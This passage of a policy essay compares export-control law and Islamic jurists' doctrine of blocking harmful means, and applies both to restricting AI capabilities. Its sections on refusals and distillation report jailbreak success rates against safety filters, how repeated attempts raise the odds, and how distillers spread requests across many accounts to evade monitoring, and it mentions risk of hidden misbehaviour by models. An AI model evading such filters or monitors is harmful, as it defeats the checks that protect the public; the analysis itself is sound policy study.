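Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, there are three ways in which unlisted goods can come to need a licence:

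- An authority informs the exporter that the goods "are or may be intended" for a listed use, such as making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or a military use in a country under an arms embargo.
- The exporter is aware that the goods are intended for such a use. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- The exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use, in a member state that has chosen to adopt this stricter rule. *Information Note* (2025) lists the national measures that governments have notified to the Commission.

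Article 5 applies the same three triggers to unlisted covert-surveillance tools, where the concern is their use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define awareness as positive knowledge, so knowing that such use is possible is not enough. But exporters must investigate the buyer and may not deliberately stay ignorant. The guidelines also limit the rule to products developed mainly for covert surveillance, which excludes ordinary billing, marketing and network-security software.

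These legal standards correspond only roughly to the jurists' tests:

| Trigger for a licence | What somebody must show | Nearest view among the jurists |
|---|---|---|
| The item is on the control list | The item meets the technical description | Ibn Taymiyya's rule that even rare harm is enough unless a greater benefit offsets it |
| EU exporter is aware | Positive knowledge of the intended misuse | The schools that, on Auda's account, forbid a sale only if the harm is certain |
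| US exporter has knowledge | Awareness of a high probability | Prevailing probability |
| EU exporter has grounds for suspicion | Specific reasons to think the goods may be meant for misuse | The Shafi'i opinion against selling grapes to a suspected winemaker |
| An EU authority sends a notice | The authority's judgement that the goods are or may be meant for misuse | None, since the evidence may be secret |

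Export control lists only partly follow Ibn Taymiyya's approach. He wanted someone to weigh the benefit, but officials list an item because of what it can do and consider the benefit only when someone applies for an export license.

A notice shifts the work of finding evidence from the seller to the government, which may know from its spies that a harmless-looking trading company belongs to a missile programme. Under the version of the US rules in GlobalSpec's *Control Policy*, an exporter who receives certain notices while goods are in transit must stop until it has a licence. Such a notice can be expensive. In April 2025, the government told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. By July, the government had said it would grant the licences after all. Exporters can't check secret evidence, so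 they depend on the government to use this power carefully.

In all of these rules, the intention that matters is mostly the buyer's. A seller who only wants the money still needs the licence. The seller's intention does matter for criminal punishment, because US prosecutors must prove that the exporter broke the law willfully. Al-Shatibi made a similar distinction between the grape merchant and his sale.

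The tests that exporters apply hardly depend on how often a product is misused. Suppose a company sells 1,000 unlisted pumps, each to a different customer, and each customer has a 2% chance of being a front for a weapons programme. The company should expect 20 pumps to reach such programmes, but it never knows of a high probability that any particular pump will. Governments deal with this kind of harm by adding the pump to the control list or by requiring licences for exports to a whole country.

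The EU's new catch-all rule for surveillance tools may cover few sales because it sets a high standard of proof. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes its use as limited so far, despite growing concern about spyware. According to Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, the United States has no equivalent and controls only the surveillance tools on the international lists. The EU rule may see little use because it deters bad sales, or because sellers seldom admit to knowing what their customers will do.

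### Encryption

Until the end of 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. A company could export a mass-market program fairly easily only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to try them and broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in the American version would have taken 2^88 times as long.

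The control did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters later published the source code in books, took them to Europe and scanned them. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in their 1999 study *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*.

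Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licence requirement violated free speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government had already moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

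American companies had to maintain weak versions of their products and lost customers to foreign rivals. Foreign users who relied on the weak versions were easier to rob. The damage continued after the rule ended because many servers still supported the short keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that an attacker could trick a modern browser and server into using these export keys, and could break into connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

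Whether the control worked depends on whom it was meant to stop. For several years it probably made most foreigners' everyday messages easier for American intelligence to read, though how useful that was is secret. A terrorist or a hostile government could get strong encryption anyway, so the control mainly removed protection from people who weren't trying very hard to get it.

### Intrusion software

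In 2013, newspapers and researchers reported that European companies sold spyware to repressive governments. That December the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree on common control lists, added entries connected with "intrusion software". *Part 772* gives the US definition of this term as software that is made to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and that extracts data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

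A security researcher who demonstrates a serious flaw often has to do the same thing. The Wassenaar entries covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. "Technology" could include a researcher's explanation of how an attack works. If a researcher in Berlin found a flaw in an American company's product, he might need a licence to email the company the details, and the product would stay vulnerable while he waited.

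The US government proposed its version in May 2015, with a licence requirement for every destination except Canada, and received hundreds of mostly critical comments. It put the proposal aside and went back to negotiate. Uncertainty alone caused some harm. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a competition in Japan at which researchers demonstrated flaws in mobile phones, because it could not easily work out which licences it would need.

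In December 2017, the Wassenaar states narrowed the entries by exempting technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and by limiting the software entry more closely to tools for commanding attacks. The United States adopted its own rules only in 2021, with a licence exception for most cybersecurity items. The exception also distinguishes between customers, for example by treating a foreign intelligence agency as more sensitive than a public library.

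There is little sign that the controls did much to stop the spyware trade. A licence requirement prevents a sale only if the licensing government objects. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the following year, after leaked documents revealed some of its customers. Israel's defence ministry licensed exports of the spyware Pegasus, which several governments used against journalists.

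Both cases support describing an act by its use, as with image editors. The 2013 text described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, while the 2017 exemptions describe what a person is doing with it. The exemptions free most defenders from the controls but do little to hinder attackers.

### Chips and model weights

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, with countries divided into tiers. The rule also added model weights to the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but not weights that anyone could download. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its model's weights,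 which would also make later control impossible.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations, and the definitions in force in August 2026 still referred to the entry for model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the resulting confusion about which parts were still valid. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally withdrew most of the old one, including the entry for weights.

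The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with a gap in the older controls, which let a Chinese company that could not import the chips rent them in a data centre abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to an operator that takes on such customers later. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

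"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. The unit multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

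and the limit is equivalent to about 760 of these chips. If 760 chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would need more than ten years for the 10^26 calculations in the January 2025 rule. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, one of the best open models of 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on a similar chip. At that rate, 760 chips could repeat the job in about five months. The limit is low for a company that wants to train the largest models and generous for one that wants to run a small model or fine-tune one.

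The control applies only if an exporter has knowledge that the computing power will go to a Chinese company, but nobody has to show that the company will help the army. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the control by saying that advanced models could support cyber-espionage and weapons development. For a chip to be conducive to a weapon, in the jurists' sense, it must go into a data centre, the data centre must serve a customer, the customer must develop a model, and the model must contribute to a weapon. The government assumes the last two steps for every Chinese customer. Article 4 of the EU regulation, by contrast, requires a link to a weapons programme or another military use.

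The rule makes one exception, for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social networks, because the government does not think they pose the same threat. The government decides case by case whether to license the remaining uses.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule is based on how often abuse happens. Most buyers in Singapore are probably honest, but Malik would have recognized this as a lawful trade in which abuse happens often enough to matter.

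### Distillation

Controls on chips and model weights do not cover a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability with much less research and computing. Developers commonly distill their own models.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies sent millions of requests through cloud providers, resellers, and proxy services that hide a customer's location. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the rival model in Reflection's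 planning trial.

The usual checks on a buyer don't work well when the buyer can split its requests across many accounts. Suppose a company wants ten million answers from an AI model in three months and uses 10,000 accounts. Each account asks about eleven questions a day, as an ordinary customer might. No single answer is dangerous, and any harm would come only from combining the answers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and share their findings with each other. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This partial measure costs companies little, but a wrongly suspected hospital or programmer would get worse answers without knowing it. An open refusal is better for them because they can complain.

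The advisory imposes no licence requirement. Distillation is not itself illegal, but the American companies' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

### Have the chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

There is fairly good evidence that the chip controls have hindered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026, The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot lacks enough good chips in China.

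Chinese companies have nevertheless produced models that are only some months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, after DeepSeek had obtained its chips. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success fit the usual decline in costs and made the controls more important. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure that May and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men have a commercial interest in the controls, since Nvidia sells chips to China when it can and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

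The two sides also disagree about what the small gap proves. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the data obtained this way. If they are right, the chip controls may have worked while the Chinese companies caught up through distillation. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). We can infer from a large number of copied answers that the companies found them useful, but not how much worse their models would have been without them.

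Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have progressed without the controls, so a six-month gap could mean that the controls delayed them by six months or that the gap would have been the same anyway. The new rule offers a better test, because Moonshot's sources made a prediction before the rule took full effect. If Moonshot loses its foreign data centres and still releases major models at the same pace, remote computing mattered less than its sources thought.

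### What suits AI and what doesn't

Licensing works best when officials can count the goods and find out who has them. AI chips meet these conditions quite well because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide. Rented computing power is harder to track, but the operator knows how many chips a customer uses and can cut the customer off.

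Chips are also several steps removed from the harm. Computing power is a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse one over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer would need one eighth as much after two years, and the limit of 760 chips would then allow what took about 6,000 chips when the rule began. A government would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capability, and would soon be licensing the computers of ordinary businesses.

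The proxy also restricts harmless uses. A Chinese company that uses 1,000 chips to predict the weather needs the same licence as one that designs cyberweapons. Testing what a model can do would distinguish them better, and some AI companies already set capability thresholds for themselves. But those tests require a model that already exists, while customs officers can count chips at a port before the model is built.

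The official notice is the most useful part of export controls to borrow for a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company usually knows too little about a user to conclude that misuse is highly probable, while a government may know that the user works for a criminal gang. A notice naming one customer lets the company refuse him without restricting other users. The government should still have to give its reasons to a court or another independent body, because the company and the customer can't judge secret evidence.

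Export controls are least suited to published model weights. Once people have copied a file, there is no shipment to stop and no buyer to check, and the PGP books show how hard it is to keep a published program inside a country. Export law mostly exempts published information, partly to protect free speech and research. So a government that wants to license a model's weights has to do it while the developer still holds the only copy, before there is any record of how people misuse them.

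## Choosing a restriction and deciding when to lift it

Licensing is one of several ways to restrict an AI capability, and far from the mildest. A company or regulator that restricts one has to choose how, and later has to notice when the reason for the restriction has gone. Muslim jurists have faced both problems. They sometimes found a gentler remedy than a ban, but some bans they supported lasted for decades on very little evidence.

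### Liability in place of a ban

The Maliki rule that made craftsmen liable for their customers' goods is a good example of the gentler remedy. A dyer who has to pay for missing cloth gains nothing by keeping it, so the rule removes the temptation without closing the trade. *The Tenth Source* quotes al-Qarafi as saying that al-Shafi'i did not accept this reasoning. The drawback is that an honest dyer may have to pay for a theft he had nothing to do with.

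An AI developer that must pay for the damage its system does has a reason to look for safeguards. It can also choose them itself, which is sensible because it usually knows the system best. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, and it lets a court presume a defect when one is likely but the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove. As with the dyer, the burden of proof moves to the party that knows what happened.

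But unlike the dyer, who pays for what he himself might steal, a developer would often be paying for a stranger's crime. So it seems fairer to hold the developer liable for leaving out a reasonable safeguard than for every crime a user commits.

Liability also works badly for catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 billion releases a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected payment is at most $2 million, so it would refuse to spend $5 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. A company can also evade liability by putting the risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

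### Monitoring and refusals

Monitoring usually catches people only after they have started to abuse a capability, and it gives honest users less privacy. People can evade it by spreading their requests over many accounts, as the distillers allegedly did, or by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

A company can monitor its own staff too. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

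Refusing certain requests stops the harm earlier. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, 86% worked without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. The filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

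These figures look very good in the filter formula, since the filters stopped about 95% of the successful attacks and lost little ordinary use. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of working, 16 attempts have a

1 − (1 − 0.044)^16 ≈ 51%

chance of at least one success. Attempts are not really independent, and a company that watches its users would probably notice somebody who met fifteen refusals in a row. So refusals work much better with monitoring than without it.

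Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the outsiders' efforts between April and September 2026. In October, Anthropic concluded that it had met its goal of having the system find at least as much as all the outsiders combined. Such a system is useful for testing a filter before release, though Anthropic evaluated the results itself.

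### Removing knowledge and limiting access

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models kept their other abilities and resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it. Filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards that can survive the publication of a model's weights. However, the models could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. Filtering can also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a developer can't make an exception for them as easily as it could with refusals.

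Vetted access makes that exception; Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its filters. Vetting disadvantages people who have a good reason for access but no institution to vouch for them, such as an independent researcher or a small clinic. Criminals can evade the check by stealing a password or bribing an employee of an approved laboratory. They may also approach the developer's own staff, who often have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that companies restrict everyone's ability to bypass the rules, including the chief executive's.

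A staged release gives defenders a head start and shows the company how people use the system before millions have it. People outside the early stages have to wait, and the head start disappears if a rival releases something similar. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

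### Withholding the weights, or not training at all

A company that keeps a model's weights private can change every other restriction later, for example by adding a filter or cutting off a customer. The drawback is that outsiders can't study the model closely, adapt it freely or run it on private data without sending that data to the company. Thieves can still copy the weights, and other developers can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs. For models that could help experts make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic thinks security will probably have to reach roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

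Not training the model prevents anyone, including the company, from misusing it, but also gives up all its benefits. OpenAI did this briefly in September 2026, when it paused the training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals will carry on. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He still wants development to slow down, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working within companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

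A limit on training can also fail if companies relabel their work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves out some safety and product work. They would still rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI. This is al-Zarkashi's precaution of blocking harmless acts that are mixed with harmful ones. It is easier to defend when it delays some computing than when it takes away someone's livelihood.

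The order of restrictions, from liability to a halt in training, is only a rough guide to how much people lose from each. A filter that refuses every medical question may do more damage than a two-week pause in training. Restrictions work best in combination because each can block a route that another leaves open.

### What triggers a safeguard

The large AI companies have written down in advance which findings should lead to which safeguards. They call these findings capability thresholds. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are the easiest to compare. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

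| Framework | Finding | What follows | How probable the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, constant testing of the filters, and security for the weights | No figure; the aim is that users do not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe |
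| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | No figure; the route to harm must be plausible |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | A review of the case for safety before release, and security for the weights | No figure; probability and size count together as expected harm |

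OpenAI has a higher threshold for models that would open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during their development too. Anthropic has a second weapons threshold, for a model that could substitute for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic makes the comparison with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Like OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, this baseline does not rise with each new release.

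All three companies start with what the model can do and don't wait for evidence that anyone has tried to use that capability. This is reasonable when one success could kill thousands. Once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model's users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

"Significantly more likely" can refer to a large relative increase in probability or a large absolute one. Suppose a model raises the chance that a given extremist group causes a catastrophe from one in ten million a year to one in a million. The chance is ten times as high, but it has risen by less than one in a million. If there are 1,000 such groups and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the extra expected harm is about $90 million a year. Whether that justifies a restriction depends on what the restriction costs.

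Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also grades risks in words. It calls one kind of hidden and severe misbehaviour by its models "very unlikely", partly because separate lines of evidence make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, their estimates of the expected harm differ by a factor of 50. Al-Shatibi's grades were no more exact, but he mostly applied them to cases with smaller potential harms, such as those involving wells and grapes.

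### A threshold that depends on a forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together used to multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, they would now multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

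In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. It told investors that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, Anthropic had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Restricting a capability because of what it probably enables means acting on a forecast. That isn't a flaw, but other people have to be able to examine the grounds for the forecast. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its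 main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about most of the reasons behind them.

### Who decides, and what rivals have to do with it

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it still promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

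A good argument for this condition is that withholding a capability prevents less harm if a rival already sells it. But the company that judges whether the lead has gone also profits from the release. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. When the argument rests heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and a separate trust must also approve the decision. This is a real check, although both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

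Abozaid (2015), in *Role of Fiqh in Islamic Finance*, describes the same conflict among religious scholars. Islamic banks employ boards of scholars to rule on whether their products are lawful. Abozaid fears that the boards will approve unlawful products to please the banks that pay them, and will claim that the public interest requires it. He would leave judgements about the public interest to a government that consults independent experts from different fields, sets a time limit and can enforce the result on every bank. He expects the boards to issue conflicting rulings because the banks compete and the boards do not coordinate. AI companies similarly set their own thresholds now.

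### A limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. All the leading companies could share these limits, which would change over time. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

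They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so companies should track how well it predicts. Suppose a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N to the word fragments that actually come next in a test. Its loss *L* and its perplexity are

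*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = e^*L*

A lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, and that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. At about 0.76, the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses are calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right fragment of code rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.76). Companies would agree not to cross a first loss limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

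Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool for tasks such as forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would need to reduce them.

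The main difficulty is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's post that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A company that had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 could halt the first stage at 0.71 and use the rest of its computing power for the second. Kaplan warns that this may be the more dangerous path. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company may not mean the same as 0.76 at another.

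The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) says more bluntly, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that the OpenAI essay is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair to Pachocki, who ties the first limit to a milestone. But Altman and Brockman name nobody outside the companies who would check the figures, though Kaplan does propose outside evaluators.

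Perplexity would probably work better as a trigger for further tests than as a limit. A company knows its model's perplexity before the second stage of training begins, so a rule could require more tests of what the model can do if the figure is low. Restrictions would then be based on the results. Used alone, a limit on perplexity has the same fault as a limit on chips, because it stops a model that predicts text well whether or not the model would help anyone do harm.

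### When a restriction should end

Jurists distinguish things forbidden in themselves from things forbidden because of something else. Abozaid's example of the second kind is a sale during Friday prayers. Selling is lawful, but a sale at that hour may make people miss the prayer. He concludes that scholars may treat such an act as lawful again if people take enough care to keep it from leading to the feared evil. Scholars are responsible for finding the conditions that would make it safe.

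Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim applied this reasoning to uncertainty in contracts. Islamic law generally forbids trade in things whose existence or quality is too uncertain, and the two jurists held that it does so because such trade leads to disputes. In their view, the contract can stand if no dispute or other harm is likely.

A restriction may also end while the danger remains, because the benefit of lifting it has grown. Ibn Taymiyya's rule about prayers with a particular occasion is one example. Ibn al-Qayyim states the general rule in *I'lam al-Muwaqqi'in*, his long work on legal reasoning: what the law forbids only to block a means becomes permissible when the benefit outweighs the danger. One of his examples is a doctor who has to look at a patient's body. Shamsuddin's list includes a modern case, a Malaysian ruling of 2016 that lets men shave their facial hair if their workplace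 requires it for safety.

An AI restriction can lose its justification in both of these ways. A new filter may remove most of the danger, or an epidemic may make a biology model much more valuable. The jurists had less reason to consider a third way. If anyone can download an equally good model, the restriction may prevent almost no harm while still burdening honest users, as happened with encryption.

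A restriction often makes it hard to get the evidence for lifting it, because if nobody can use a model, nobody can observe how often people would misuse it. A staged release provides some evidence, but ruling out rare misuse takes many users. Suppose 300 people use a model for a year and none of them misuses it. If 1% of people would misuse it, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 in the same way, the company would need about 300,000 users. Vetted users are also likely to be more honest than the public. For rare and very grave harms, tests of what a model enables are therefore better grounds for lifting a restriction than a trial period without misuse.

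### The Saudi ban on women driving

Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving is the clearest modern case of a restriction that lasted too long. Until 1990 only custom kept women from driving. In November of that year a group of women drove through Riyadh in protest, and the country's senior scholars issued a fatwa against women driving. Whitaker (2010) reports in *Saudis debate women drivers* that the interior ministry then made the ban official, saying it protected sacred values and kept women away from temptation and other evils. Supporters appealed to the principle of blocking the means, arguing that women who drove might be sexually harassed.

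Harassment is a real harm, but the argument needed evidence that driving made it more likely. The ban kept anyone from gathering much evidence on this inside the country, but evidence was available from every other Muslim country, where women drove. The ban also caused harm, because a woman who could not drive often had to hire a male driver and sit alone in a car with him, which is close to the seclusion that jurists use as a standard example of a means to be blocked.

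The ban restrained the possible victims rather than the possible offenders. Saudi Arabia had no general law against sexual harassment until 2018. Such a law would have been a narrower remedy, aimed at offenders.

Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving stayed in place after conditions changed. In 2010 a son of the late Grand Mufti Bin Baz argued on television that the fatwa belonged to the time of the Gulf War, when the arrival of American troops had caused alarm about foreign influence. He added that fear of harassment amounted to distrust of the country's own moral education. Nobody had to review the ban by a set date, and Whitaker points out that only a new fatwa or a royal decree could remove it.

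King Salman ended the ban on women driving by decree in September 2017. According to the decree, most of the senior scholars considered driving permissible in principle. They said the remaining objections were about evils that driving might lead to, which were neither certain nor of prevailing probability, and which safeguards could deal with. Someone with authority could therefore have ended the ban at any time since 1990 by applying the standard of proof that jurists had used for centuries.

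Women in Saudi Arabia began to drive legally on 24 June 2018. Mekay reports in *Saudi Arabia lifts ban on driving for women after lengthy campaign* that thousands applied for licences at once, and cites an estimate that the change could add as much as $90 billion to economic output by 2030. Even a tenth of that would be a large loss to accept because of an untested fear. According to activists and rights groups, at least 12 women were in prison when the ban ended, including some who had campaigned against it.

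In *Women Driving in Saudi Arabia*, Lala (2025) examines the ban's legal basis and calls the ban a flagrant case of juristic overreach. Lala also surveyed Saudi women five years after the ban ended. Most thought that life had improved greatly, though they said the struggle for equality was far from over, and some people resisted the reforms as pandering to the West. Most also wanted more safety, which they did not feel they had under the system of male guardianship. A survey of opinions can't show whether harassment rose or fell, but this finding counts against the claim that the ban protected women, since the wider system of restrictions did not make them feel safe.

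### Smaller cases of overuse

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Malaysia in 2020, when a mufti prohibited two popular apps. Shamsuddin reports that he prohibited FaceApp because it lets people see themselves as the other sex, which he feared could lead some to change their gender, and that he prohibited TikTok even for users who dress modestly. Shamsuddin classes both apps as moderately conducive to the feared result, but gives no figure for how often either leads to it. Prohibiting only the FaceApp filter that changes a person's apparent sex, and only indecent videos on TikTok, would have addressed most of the mufti's concerns.

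Egypt's official fatwa body warned against overusing the doctrine in 2012, and it advises muftis to weigh benefits and harms each time they apply it. Shamsuddin also cites the twentieth-century Tunisian scholar Ibn Ashur, who asked how much the community needs a thing and whether people could get the same benefit another way. The driving ban fails that test badly, because most Saudi cities had little public transport.

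### Rules for a restriction that can end

Most of these mistakes would have been easier to correct if the people who imposed the restriction had written down a few things at the start. Suppose a company decides that its biology model will not help the public make viruses more contagious. It could publish an order with five parts:

1. The harm is an epidemic started by somebody who could not have made the virus without the model. "Danger to society" would be too vague, because no finding could ever show that it had gone.
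2. One named executive makes the decision and answers for it. An outside body can overrule her, since her employer may gain from a restriction that is too weak, or from one that keeps out a competitor.
3. A researcher who meets a refusal can appeal to somebody who did not design the filter, and gets an answer within a week. The appeals also show the company what the filter costs.
4. The company reviews the order after six months, or sooner if it releases a much more capable model.
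5. The public restriction ends if a trial rules out an increase of more than five percentage points in the share of novices who complete the laboratory work.

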